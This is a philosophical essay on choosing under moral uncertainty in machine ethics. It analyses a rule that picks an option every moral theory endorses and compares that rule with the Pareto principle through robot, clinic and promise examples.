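# Choosing what every moral theory endorses: a decision rule for machine ethics and its relation to the Pareto principle

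## Moral uncertainty and the choices a machine faces

The unanimous-endorsement rule is for choosing when nobody knows which moral theory is correct. It requires choosing an option on the menu (the set of available options) if every theory under consideration endorses it. A moral theory here is anything that ranks those options morally. Utilitarianism ranks them by the well-being they produce, while a deontological theory ranks them by whether they respect certain duties and prohibitions. The rule is weaker than the better-known Pareto principle from economics, which also excludes any option that all the theories rank below some other option. Such rules matter to people who build artificial agents because these agents may have to act where moral theories conflict.

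*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. Two rooms are on fire, and FROBO can deal with only one. The right-hand room holds an unconscious patient who will die without help, and the left-hand room holds insulin, which is extremely hard to replace during the blockade. If the left-hand room held only spare furniture instead, a utilitarian theory would rank the right-hand room first because a life matters more than furniture. A deontological theory with the single rule "fight fires in rooms where someone is in immediate danger" would also rank it first. Under the unanimous-endorsement rule, FROBO would go right, and nobody would have to choose between the two theories beforehand.

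When the insulin is put back into the example, the duty still favours the patient, but the utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, at least on FROBO's forecast that the blockade will last and many diabetics will need it. This conflict is partly about facts. In Szabo and Modgil's story, the robot is short of time and computing power, and a more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. A better forecast might therefore have restored unanimity. But if the blockade really will last, the two theories conflict even when all the facts are known, and FROBO needs another way to choose.

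### Why designers cannot simply pick a theory

Machine ethics is the project of giving artificial agents explicit moral reasoning. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, contrast it with value alignment, in which developers shape a system's behaviour more indirectly, typically through learning from human feedback. They observe that no moral theory comes close to being widely accepted. If one were, and a computer could apply or approximate it, building it into machines would be mostly an engineering problem.

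A designer could pick one moral theory, but would lack a good reason to be so confident in the choice. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, the main book-length treatment of the subject, give three grounds for doubt. Ethics is difficult, and one mistake about one consideration can overturn a whole view. Equally intelligent and well-read people disagree about it. People are also overconfident in general. In research the book cites, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. This last argument applies to ethics only by analogy, since nobody can check moral beliefs against known answers, but the analogy seems fair. The result is moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what matters morally and how much, rather than about what will happen.

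If the public is asked to settle the question, someone still has to decide whose preferences count, how to elicit them and which procedure should combine them. Baum and Slavkovik argue that each of these is itself a moral decision. A program that consults several theories also faces a practical obstacle. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) point out that different theories need different representations of the same situation: utilitarianism needs numerical values, deontology needs duties, and virtue ethics needs some account of moral character.

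In 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed that designers build moral uncertainty into the machine. It would assign a degree of confidence to each of several moral theories, then choose by a voting procedure, taken from MacAskill's work, that takes those degrees into account. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge introduced the proposal in *Minds and Machines Special Edition Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* and raised several objections. It seems to assume that there is one correct moral theory and that each candidate has some probability of being it, which many moral theorists would deny. It may turn a moral question into a political one about how to adjudicate between rival camps. Its mathematical style may suit consequentialists, who are used to trade-offs, better than absolutists. They also noted that one could keep a human in the loop instead.

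These objections are not equally strong. Szabo and Modgil interpret the degrees of confidence as the shares of a population that favour each theory, so nobody has to believe in a single moral truth, though the political worry then becomes more pressing. Consulting a human works only when one is available. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), where FROBO also appears, the robot's whole purpose is to contain fires in rooms that human firefighters have not yet reached. The complaint about absolutists is harder to dismiss, and it depends on how much numerical information a method requires from each theory.

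### Credence, choiceworthiness and stakes

An agent's credence in a moral theory is its degree of belief in that theory, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The credences in all the theories under consideration add up to 1. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons that theory gives for choosing it. Szabo and Modgil write a theory as a function *t* that assigns a real number *t(a)* to each action *a*. This notation is convenient but can make a theory look more precise than it is.

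Some theories only put options in order. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example. On this reading, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 2, 1 represent such an ordinal theory equally well, because only their order matters. Other theories measure how much better one option is than another. Suppose a utilitarian theory treats saving person A for certain as just as good as a 50% chance of saving both B and C and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The theory then treats the step from saving nobody to saving one person as equal to the step from saving one to saving two. Such a theory uses an interval scale, like Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the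 ratios between differences unchanged.

It is debatable whether any credible theory is purely ordinal. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* considers three options: give $5000 to a malaria charity, give $4999 to it, or bomb a school. A purely ordinal theory can rank these correctly, but it cannot represent the second as slightly worse than the first and the third as enormously worse. That seems absurd, and perhaps nobody should give such a theory any credence. A more plausible theory would have rough magnitudes, with some options much worse than others but no exact numbers for how much worse.

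Two theories may each have an interval scale but no common unit. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism by the mean. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average well-being. If average well-being is now 1, the policy raises the total from 6 billion to 12 billion and lowers the average by 0.5. If one unit of total well-being counts the same as one unit of average well-being, the gain under total utilitarianism is 12 billion times the loss under average utilitarianism. An agent that weighs these amounts by its credences will favour the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism.

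Under another exchange rate, a unit of average happiness counts as one unit for each of the 6 billion people now alive. The policy then loses once credence in average utilitarianism exceeds two-thirds. If the rate is based on the enlarged population of 24 billion instead, the threshold drops to one-third. An agent with equal credence in the two theories therefore adopts the policy at the first rate and rejects it at the second, and nothing in either theory settles which rate is right. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares the problem to setting exchange rates between currencies without a market. He regards the one-for-one rate as implausible and every alternative as arbitrary.

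An intertheoretic comparison is a claim that a difference on one theory is larger or smaller than a difference on another. MacAskill and colleagues think such comparisons are sometimes easy. For example, two versions of utilitarianism that differ only on whether animals count agree about humans, so saving a human life can serve as the common unit. This seems right, but it offers little help with FROBO, whose two theories share no obvious unit. Even theories as similar as total and average utilitarianism may not be easy to compare.

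### Five ways to choose when theories conflict

Philosophers have proposed a range of methods for choosing under moral uncertainty, and they differ mostly in how much of this information they use.

The simplest approach, My Favourite Theory, is to do what is permitted by the theory in which you have the most credence. It requires no comparisons between theories, but it needs a way of counting them. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who has 10% credence in ethical egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, with the 90% split evenly among ten slightly different versions of utilitarianism. Each version gets 9%, so egoism is the favourite.

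My Favourite Option avoids this result. It selects the option most likely to be permissible, adding up credence across all the theories that permit it. If the ten versions of utilitarianism permit the same act, that act receives their combined credence of 90%, however finely one divides the theories.

The Borda rule, which comes from voting theory, uses each theory's whole ranking. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The rule weights each score by the credence in that theory and selects the option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate its appeal with a judge who can convict a man she believes innocent (A), order a retrial (B) or acquit him and set off a deadly riot (C). She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 34% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 31% in one that ranks them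 C, B, A. Both of the "favourite" methods select conviction. Under the Borda rule, the retrial, which is the only option that no theory ranks last, wins with a total of 0.68, against −0.08 for acquittal and −0.60 for conviction.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness treats moral uncertainty the way standard decision theory treats uncertainty about facts. For each option, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory and adds the results, then chooses the option with the highest sum. MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the default method when the theories have interval scales and a common unit. Critics object that it is open to fanaticism, where a theory with tiny credence can determine the decision because its stakes are gigantic.

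The last method treats the theories as parties to a negotiation. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) starts from a "disagreement point", a fallback against which each theory's gains are measured. It then selects the option, or lottery over options, that maximises the product of those gains, each raised to the power of the credence in that theory. The method needs no common unit across theories, but someone has to stipulate the fallback, which in real bargaining is whatever happens if talks fail.

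A table adapted from one of Gustafsson's shows how much these methods can differ. An agent can go up or down. Columns T1 and T2 give the choiceworthiness of each option according to two theories.

| Option | T1 (credence 0.6) | T2 (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 |
| Down | 4 | 4 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 4 |

My Favourite Theory recommends going up, because T1 has the higher credence and ranks going up first. Maximising expected choiceworthiness recommends going down, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 4, compared with 3.4 for going up. The larger stakes on T2 (three units, against one on T1) outweigh the gap in credence. Going up would have the higher expected choiceworthiness only if credence in T1 exceeded 0.75. With only two options, My Favourite Option and the Borda rule give the same result as My Favourite Theory.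 If lotteries are allowed and each theory's fallback is its worst available result, the bargaining method recommends going up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4.

The answer "down" depends on the two columns having the same unit. If we divide T2's numbers by ten, up is worth 0.1 and down 0.4. T2 is still the same theory, because its numbers are only an interval scale. But the expectations become 3.04 for up and 2.56 for down, so the recommendation changes to up.

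### What unanimity does without

When an option ranks first on every theory, each term in its expected value is as large as any available option can make it. It therefore remains the best choice however the credences are shifted or the theories rescaled, and the agent needs neither credences nor intertheoretic comparisons to choose it. Purely ordinal theories and absolutist theories can take part on equal terms, since all that matters is what each theory ranks first.

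This helps a designer because credences are hard to obtain. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) tries to estimate something like them from data, using a statistical model of people's choices to sort a society into a few classes with distinct moral preferences. Such estimates will have errors, and moral views change. An error that moved T1's credence in the table from 0.6 to 0.8 would reverse which option has the higher expectation, while no error in the credences can change a unanimous verdict. However, the rule gives no recommendation in the table, because T1 ranks up first and T2 ranks down first.

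Unanimity should also appeal to people who reject the other methods. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Hedden, hold that moral uncertainty does not change what one ought to do, which is whatever the true theory requires. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case either dish is fine, but she also finds it somewhat plausible that it does, in which case the risotto is better. It seems clear that she should order the risotto, even without knowing her credences or how bad the foie gras would be. A sceptic may still deny that Jane's uncertainty gives her any reason to do so. But both views permit the risotto, so if either is true, she does nothing wrong by the sceptic's own standard.

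## What it means for every theory to endorse an option

Jane's dinner shows why "endorse" needs a definition. One of the two views she takes seriously ranks the risotto above the foie gras, and the other treats the dishes as equally acceptable. Both views endorse the risotto only if a tie for first place counts as endorsement.

Let *M* be the menu of options, *T*₁, …, *Tₙ* the theories under consideration, and *Eᵢ(M)* the set of options on the menu that theory *Tᵢ* endorses. If at least one option belongs to all of the sets *E*₁*(M)*, …, *Eₙ(M)*, the rule is to choose such an option. Otherwise, the rule gives no recommendation. Its recommendations therefore depend on what it means for a theory to endorse an option.

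### Four meanings of "endorse"

Suppose a patient refuses her medicine. Her care robot can hide the dose in her food (H), drop the matter (D) or call a nurse (N). A welfare theory ranks the options N, H, D, from best to worst, because a nurse will probably persuade her to take the medicine, and even a hidden dose does her more good than none. A duty theory ranks them N, D, H, because under that theory deceiving patients is a serious wrong and neglecting them is a lesser one. A care theory, which focuses on trust and relationships, also ranks them N, D, H, because a patient who finds medicine in her food may stop trusting whoever feeds her.

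On the strict reading, a theory endorses an option if it ranks that option above every other available option. All three theories rank N first, so the robot should call the nurse. If no nurse is on duty, N is unavailable, and the welfare theory ranks H first while the other two rank D first. The rule then gives no recommendation, because it requires all three theories to endorse the same option, not just a majority.

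On the broad reading, a theory endorses every option that is best or tied for best. Suppose the duty theory assessed options only for deception, so that N and D tied for first place. The rule would then no longer apply on the strict reading, but on the broad reading it would still select N, because every theory endorses N and the welfare theory does not endorse D. The broad reading also covers Jane's case. If several options were joint best on every theory, the agent could choose any of them.

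"Endorse" could also mean "require" or merely "permit". For most purposes, MacAskill and colleagues call an option permissible exactly when no available option is more choiceworthy. On that convention, permitting an option is the same as endorsing it on the broad reading, and requiring it is the same as endorsing it on the strict reading. These equivalences fail for the many theories that allow supererogation, which means doing more good than duty demands. A duty theory might forbid deceiving the patient and hold that calling a nurse is better than dropping the matter, but optional. It would then rank N first without requiring it. If "endorse" meant "require", the rule would give the robot no recommendation even though every theory ranks N first.

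Permission has the opposite problem. Suppose missing one dose does little harm, so a lenient welfare theory permits all three options, while the duty and care theories permit only N and D. A rule based on permission then cannot choose between N and D, although every theory ranks N higher. If the nurse were off duty, the rule would select D, which the welfare theory ranks last.

The looser the meaning of "endorse", the more often every theory endorses some option, and the more often the rule constrains the agent. A rule based on permission therefore needs more defence than one based on requirement.

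### The argument from certainty

If the true moral theory is among those under consideration, and all of them endorse an option, then the true theory endorses it too. The agent can be certain of this without knowing which theory is true. How useful this certainty is depends on what "endorse" means.

| "Endorses" means | What is certain about the endorsed option | What is certain about the alternatives |
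|---|---|---|
| Requires | It is the right choice | Each of them is wrong |
| Ranks uniquely best (strict) | It is the best | Each of them is worse, though perhaps not wrong |
| Ranks among the best (broad) | Nothing on the menu is better | None is better, though some may be equally good |
| Permits | It is not wrong | Nothing |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes what you objectively ought to do, which depends on how things really are, from what you subjectively ought to do, which takes your uncertainty into account. It calls it natural to think that if you are sure you objectively ought to do something, then you subjectively ought to do it. This principle applies directly when every theory requires N, so by this principle the agent subjectively ought to do N.

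The sure-thing principle from decision theory supports the same conclusion. Under this principle, you ought to choose an option if you ought to choose it supposing some proposition is true, you also ought to choose it supposing the proposition is false, and you cannot influence which is the case. The robot cannot influence which moral theory is true.

A theory may rank N first without requiring it, so the strict and broad readings need a principle about what is better. MacAskill and colleagues call one option more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same beliefs and options would prefer it. Such an agent would presumably prefer an option she is certain is better. On the broad reading, she is certain only that N is no worse than D and that it is better on some theory she takes seriously. That still seems enough for her to prefer N, because choosing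 D would risk doing something morally worse with no chance of doing something better.

If "endorse" means "permit", the argument shows only that the option is certainly not wrong. That is a reason in its favour, but several options may be certainly permissible, and it is unclear why such an option should always take priority over one that is very probably permissible.

### When permission becomes a requirement

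Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, argue that unanimous permission should not make an option required. They imagine Sue, who has just received $30,000 and is 99% confident that she may spend it as she likes. She gives the remaining 1% to Peter Singer's view that spending surplus money on luxuries is wrong, which in this example requires her to give it all to poverty relief. She also thinks that keeping the money would be only a minor wrong, if it is wrong at all. Giving it all away is the one option both theories permit. A rule that turned unanimous permission into a requirement would therefore make her give away everything to avoid a 1% chance of a minor wrong.

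In another of Barry and Tomlin's cases, Sue can visit a friend in hospital or a lonely stranger. Visiting only the friend is mildly wrong under one theory, and visiting only the stranger is mildly wrong under the other. Under both, people may decide for themselves whether to end their lives. Suicide is the only option both theories permit, as they set up the case, so the rule would require it. Neither theory requires suicide, and Sue might find any theory that did repugnant.

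They trace the problem to theories that assess the range of options a person has, as well as each option separately. They compare this to two professors awarding a prize. One names student A. The other names A, B and C for joint work, and would rather give no prize than give it to any one of them alone. A committee that chose the name on both lists would give the prize to A alone, which the second professor thinks is worse than giving no prize.

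Barry and Tomlin propose to evaluate sets of options instead. Suppose one theory, with 40% credence, permits only A, and scores A at 0, B at −1 and C at −20. Another, with 60% credence, permits all three but objects to having too little choice. It scores the set {A} at −10, {A, B} at −2 and {A, B, C} at 0. Within the first theory, a set's score is the average of its members' scores. The totals are then:

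- {A}: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−10) = −6
- {A, B}: 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × (−2) = −1.4
- {A, B, C}: 0.4 × (−7) + 0.6 × 0 = −2.8

The set {A, B} does better than either of the other sets, so the agent may choose B, although only A is certain to be permissible.

The broad reading has this problem too. If the second theory ranks A, B and C equally, both theories endorse A on the broad reading but only one endorses B, so the rule selects A. Even the strict reading can be demanding. If Sue's favoured theory holds that giving more is always better but never obligatory, both of her theories rank giving everything first, so the rule requires her to do it.

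The best reply, I think, would be too quick if it simply denied the force of these cases.

Barry and Tomlin, though, distinguish what it would be morally best for an uncertain agent to do from what she may permissibly do, and their answer concerns permissibility. The unanimous-endorsement rule is more plausible as an account of what is best, since it then implies only that giving everything is Sue's best option. The demandingness worry also has less force for a care robot, which has no money or private life that a range of permissible options would protect. And the option-set method requires comparisons across theories for sets of options as well as single options, which Barry and Tomlin admit makes an already difficult problem harder.

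### Options that every theory condemns

The rule should not be extended to forbid options that no theory endorses. Suppose two theories assign the values *a* = (10, −100), *b* = (−100, 10) and *c* = (9, 9), with the first theory's value listed first. Neither theory ranks *c* first, but *c* is nearly the best option on both, while *a* is a disaster on the second theory and *b* is a disaster on the first.

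If the theories share a unit and have equal credence, *a* and *b* each have an expected choiceworthiness of −45, and *c* has 9. Option *a* overtakes *c* only when credence in the first theory exceeds 109/110, or about 99.1%. The exchange rate hardly matters either, since at equal credence *c* remains the best choice unless a unit on one theory is worth more than 109 units on the other. But *c*'s advantage does depend on the sizes of the gaps between options. If the theories supplied only rankings, the Borda rule would give all three options a score of zero at equal credence.

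In Barry and Tomlin's version, ten people are drowning. Sue can kill a bystander to save all ten, mildly harm the bystander to save eight, or do nothing. On a consequentialist theory, these options score 0, −2 and −20, where 0 means permissible and lower numbers mean worse wrongs. On a theory that gives great weight to not doing harm, they score −20, −2 and 0. If Sue has 51% credence in the first theory and 49% in the second, then under My Favourite Theory she should kill the bystander. Barry and Tomlin think she should choose the mild harm, even though it is wrong on both theories. They see no contradiction, because an option can be objectively wrong and still be permissible relative to the agent's moral beliefs.

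The care robot could face a similar choice when no nurse is on duty. Suppose it can ask the patient again in an hour (R). The welfare theory might rank the options H, R, D, while the other two theories rank them D, R, H. No theory ranks R first, but R could still be the sensible choice if, according to each theory, it is nearly as good as the option that theory ranks first.

When all the theories endorse N, they agree on a particular option, whereas when they all condemn *c*, they agree only that some other option is better and disagree about which. If they all ranked the same alternative above *c*, then *c* would be dominated, and the case against it would be much stronger.

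The same point applies to factual uncertainty, as shown by a well-known example from Frank Jackson that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Jill, a doctor, can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She is certain that A is not objectively the best choice, but she should still prescribe it. So being certain that she objectively ought "not to prescribe A" does not settle what she should do. The argument from certainty therefore has to be restricted to single options, which excludes "not prescribing A" because it covers both prescribing B and prescribing C.

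### Why sceptics can accept the verdict

Like Harman and Hedden, Weatherson (2014) denies that moral uncertainty affects what one ought to do. In *Running Risks Morally*, he defends normative externalism, the view that the most important norms for guiding and evaluating action are external to the agent. He denies that moral recklessness is a distinct wrong. Someone motivated to avoid it, he argues, would be guilty of "moral fetishism", caring about rightness as such instead of the things that make acts right.

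Harman (2015) argues that if moral uncertainty did matter in this way, believing a false moral view would excuse wrongdoing, and it does not. One of her examples is a Mafia member who sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, replies that the norms for blame may differ from those for rational choice, so the Mafia member could be blameworthy even if he acted rationally given his beliefs.

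This dispute matters most when theories disagree. Harman's *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* opens with a person who is 90% sure that an act is required and that failing to do it would be a minor wrong, but 10% confident that the act is deeply wrong. Someone who weighs moral risks may tell her to refrain. On Harman's view, what she should do depends on whether the act is in fact required.

When every theory requires N and one of them is true, Harman's principle also implies that the robot should call the nurse, but only because the true theory requires it. If all three theories were false and the true one required the robot to respect the refusal and drop the matter, Harman would say that it should do so, even though all three require N.

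Unanimity also removes a difficulty for the sceptics. Tarsney asks how someone who accepts their view should decide when she does not know which theory is true. He thinks she must either follow her best guess, which amounts to My Favourite Theory, or choose without any rational basis. If every candidate theory requires the same option, she can do what the true theory requires without identifying it.

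The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by Podgorski that when an agent's moral and factual beliefs are linked, ignoring the moral beliefs can lead to options that are certain to be worse than an alternative. Suppose the robot is unsure whether to trust a handbook. If the handbook is right, the welfare theory is true and the nurse is gentle. If it is wrong, the duty theory is true and the nurse is rough, but her roughness doesn't matter under the duty theory. In both cases, calling her is better than dropping the matter. Now suppose the welfare theory is true. On this theory, calling a gentle nurse is better than dropping the matter by 1, and calling a rough one is worse by 10. A sceptic who combines the welfare theory with the robot's 50% credence that the nurse is rough gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5, and rejects N. To avoid this, one has to evaluate each option under a theory using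 the facts the robot would expect if that theory were true.

### Who has stated the rule

None of these works states the rule in exactly this form, but MacAskill and colleagues come close. They write that there is something important to be said against choosing A when A is impermissible and B permissible according to every theory in which you have credence. This rules out only A, whereas the unanimous-endorsement rule, on the broad reading, also rules out a further option that some theories permit and others forbid.

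Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) considers the principle, which Barry and Tomlin quote, that one should choose an action with the maximum probability of being morally right. An option that every theory permits has probability 1 of being right, so this principle includes the permission version of the rule. It also applies when the theories disagree. If only the best option counts as right, it would rule out the compromise *c*, which then has no chance of being right.

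In 2013 MacAskill formulated Dominance over Theories, which Tarsney quotes. Under this principle, you should choose *x* over *y* if some theories give you reason to choose *x* over *y* and none gives you reason to choose *y* over *x*. The principle compares two options at a time, so it can apply even when no option is best on every theory. MacAskill found that it can produce a cycle. Suppose one theory ranks O above P and finds Q incomparable with both, another ranks P above Q and finds O incomparable with both, and a third ranks Q above O and finds P incomparable with both. The principle then favours O over P, P over Q, and Q over O.

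The broad reading has the same problem if it counts incomparable options as tied. It selects O from a menu of O and P, P from a menu of P and Q, and Q from a menu of Q and O, but selects none when all three are available. MacAskill solved this for his principle by requiring that the remaining theories give equal reason to choose either option, so incomparable options no longer count as tied. The same restriction would work for the broad reading.

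But it creates a difficulty with moral nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. If nihilism also denies that any two options are equally good, it endorses nothing and can block every recommendation. Tarsney addresses this with John Broome's definition of equality. Roughly, two options are equally good if neither is better than the other and they are better than, and worse than, exactly the same things. Any two options trivially meet this definition under nihilism, but O and Q in the circular example do not, because O is better than P and Q is not. The definition has to be applied to everything the theory ranks, because the difference between O and Q would disappear on a menu of only those two. With ties defined this way, N would still be recommended on the broad reading if nihilism were added to the care robot's three theories. On the strict reading, nihilism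 would block N because nihilism ranks nothing first.

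## How the rule differs from the Pareto principle

Economists apply the Pareto principle to people. Its weak form, as Chang (2000) states it in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, is that if every individual prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* is socially preferable to *y*. The strong form requires only that at least one individual prefers *x* and nobody prefers *y*. Welfare Pareto, the version stated in terms of well-being, is that one outcome is better than another if it is better for some people and worse for nobody.

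Writers on moral uncertainty have applied the Pareto principle to moral theories instead of people. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) train simple artificial agents to act on several moral theories at once, treating the theories as voters. They want the voting system to ensure, among other things, that the agent does not choose action B if every theory ranks action A above it. This is weak Pareto across theories. The strong form also excludes B if every theory ranks A at least as high and only some rank it higher.

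Welfare Pareto is a moral claim, which a moral theory can accept or reject. Pareto across theories is about how to choose when you don't know which moral theory is true, and someone who rejects welfare Pareto can still accept Pareto across theories. The two are easy to confuse because the arithmetic looks the same. The pair (6, 6) could be the well-being of two people or the choiceworthiness of one option on two theories, and in both cases it beats (5, 5).

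Gustafsson gives the main reason for accepting the rule. An uncertain agent doesn't know which theory's evaluations are correct, but she does know how her plans compare within each theory. If one plan is worse than another on every theory, she is certain that it is worse. Gustafsson states weak and strong versions of the rule for whole plans of action, comparing their expected moral value assuming each theory in turn is true. He suggests that the strong version may be the closest one can get to maximising expected choiceworthiness without comparing units across theories.

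### Why Pareto across theories implies the rule

Suppose every theory ranks option *a* strictly above every other option on the menu. Weak Pareto then excludes all the other options. It does not exclude *a*, because no theory ranks anything above it. The agent has to choose something, so it chooses *a*, as the strict reading of the unanimous-endorsement rule requires.

Weak Pareto requires the agent to choose *a* only if the agent has to choose something. A program that returned an error message whenever its theories disagreed about second place would satisfy weak Pareto, because it would never choose a dominated option, but it would fail to choose *a* in those cases. The remedy is to include "do nothing" among the options whenever it is a real possibility, so that the theories rank it with the rest.

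Strong Pareto yields the broad reading in much the same way. Suppose some option *a* is best or tied for best on every theory, and let *y* be an option that at least one theory does not rank among the best.

1. Every theory ranks *a* at least as high as *y*, because *a* is among the best on every theory.
2. Some theory ranks another option *z* above *y*. That theory ranks *a* at least as high as *z*, so it ranks *a* above *y*.
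3. Strong Pareto therefore excludes *y*.

Only the options that are best on every theory remain, and the agent may choose any of them. Weak Pareto would not be enough to exclude the foie gras from Jane's dinner, since one of her two views has no strict preference between the dishes, but strong Pareto does exclude it.

The first step assumes that each theory can compare any two options. If a theory finds *a* and *y* incomparable, it ranks nothing above *a*, but it does not rank *a* at least as high as *y* either. That is why strong Pareto does not support choosing O over P in the circular example, where two of the three theories cannot compare them. The proof works once incomparable options no longer count as ties.

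### Where Pareto applies and the rule does not

The converse fails because Pareto can exclude an option even when no option is ranked first by every theory. Suppose one theory ranks four options *a*, *x*, *y*, *b*, from best to worst, and another ranks them *b*, *x*, *y*, *a*. Both rank *x* above *y*, so weak Pareto excludes *y*. The theories rank different options first, so the rule gives no recommendation. An agent that chose *y* would violate Pareto without violating the rule.

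When no nurse is on duty, the care robot could hide the dose, drop the matter, ask again in an hour, or ask again in an hour and scold the patient for refusing. The welfare and duty theories still disagree about which option is best and which is worst, but both rank the two ways of asking again in the middle and prefer asking without scolding. Scolding her would be foolish, but the unanimous-endorsement rule does not forbid it.

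| Principle | Implies the strict reading? | Implies the broad reading? | Excludes *y* in the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto across theories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak Pareto across theories | Yes | No | Yes |
| Broad reading of the rule | Yes | Itself | No |
| Strict reading of the rule | Itself | No | No |

A simple count shows roughly how much weaker the rule is than the Pareto principle. If one theory strictly ranks four options, a second could strictly rank them in 24 orders, only six of which put the same option first. But 23 of the 24, all except the exact reverse of the first ranking, agree with the first theory about at least one pair, which is enough for the Pareto principle to exclude an option. Real theories have more in common than random orderings, so they should agree on the best option more often than this, but the gap between the two principles is still large.

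The rule and the Pareto principle are equivalent when the menu has only two options, because if every theory ranks *x* above *y*, then every theory ranks *x* first. They differ on larger menus, unless a further condition links the choices an agent makes from large menus to those it makes from small ones.

One reason to settle for the weaker rule, despite the scolding example, is that Pareto can conflict with other conditions designers want. Ecoffet and Lehman appeal to Arrow's impossibility theorem, on which a deterministic voting system that satisfies both Pareto and the independence of irrelevant alternatives must be a dictatorship, with one predetermined theory deciding everything. Designers therefore usually give up one of the two conditions. Szabo and Modgil note that people often regard weak Pareto as noncontroversial, but they defend a class of methods that violates it. Someone who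 gives up Pareto can still ask whether the agent will choose an option that every theory ranks first.

### A promise that makes everyone worse off

Suppose an executor promised a dying woman that he would never sell her orchard. Her two children are now the only people his decision affects. Each will have a well-being of 5 if he keeps the promise and 6 if he sells. He takes seriously a duty theory, on which promises to the dead are binding, and a virtue theory, on which a trustworthy person would keep this one. Both theories require him to keep the promise.

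The unanimous-endorsement rule therefore requires him to keep the promise, which leaves the children at (5, 5) when they could have had (6, 6). Pareto across theories gives the same verdict, since both theories rank keeping the promise above breaking it. Welfare Pareto favours the sale, at least as far as outcomes go. So neither the rule nor Pareto across theories presupposes welfare Pareto.

A defender of the duty theory might accept welfare Pareto and agree that (6, 6) is the better outcome, but still hold that the executor may not break his word to bring it about. The duty theory and welfare Pareto must conflict only if we add that people ought always to bring about the better outcome, or if we read welfare Pareto as a principle about choices.

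If we add a welfarist theory, which ranks options only by people's well-being, the theories no longer agree on the best option, because the welfarist theory ranks selling first. The rule then gives no recommendation, and neither does Pareto across theories. This would be so even if the executor had only 1% credence in the welfarist theory. Whether a theory with so little credence should be able to block a recommendation depends on which theories ought to count.

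The rule can also fail to enforce welfare Pareto even when every theory accepts that principle. Suppose a clinic has ten units of painkiller for two patients. It can give them all to the first patient (10, 0), give them all to the second (0, 10), split them equally (5, 5), or spill two units and split the rest (4, 4). One theory gives absolute priority to the patient who arrived first, and the other to the younger patient, who arrived second. The first theory ranks the options (10, 0), (5, 5), (4, 4), (0, 10), and the second ranks them (0, 10), (5, 5), (4, 4), (10, 0). Pareto across theories excludes (4, 4) because both theories rank it below (5, 5), but the rule does not exclude it, even though it is also worse for both patients.

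### Sen's conflict between liberty and Pareto

The best-known case against welfare Pareto comes from Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. A prude and a lewd person have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would like to read it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more. From best to worst, their preferences are:

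- Prude: nobody reads, the prude reads, the lewd person reads.
- Lewd person: the prude reads, the lewd person reads, nobody reads.

If people have the right to decide what they read, then "the lewd person reads" beats "nobody reads", because that choice is the lewd person's. "Nobody reads" beats "the prude reads", because that choice is the prude's. But both of them prefer "the prude reads" to "the lewd person reads", so the first beats the second under welfare Pareto, and every option is beaten by another.

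Sen concluded that welfare Pareto is unacceptable as a universal rule. Allan Gibbard proposed making the rights alienable instead, so that the prude and the lewd person could sign a contract for the prude alone to read the book. Sen objected that under this solution personal rights always give way to Pareto. Chang sides with Gibbard, arguing that it would be paternalistic to stop two consenting adults from making the bargain.

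Sen's result shows that no single theory can respect both kinds of right and also welfare Pareto for every set of preferences people might have. It doesn't show that moral theories conflict, or that Pareto across theories is mistaken, because the prude and the lewd person are people with preferences, not moral theories. But it does give a reason why moral theories might differ about welfare Pareto. Two liberal theories that counted only what each person wants to read himself would both rank "the lewd person reads" first. The rule would then select that outcome, although both people prefer a different one. If Gibbard's view were added, the theories would no longer all agree.

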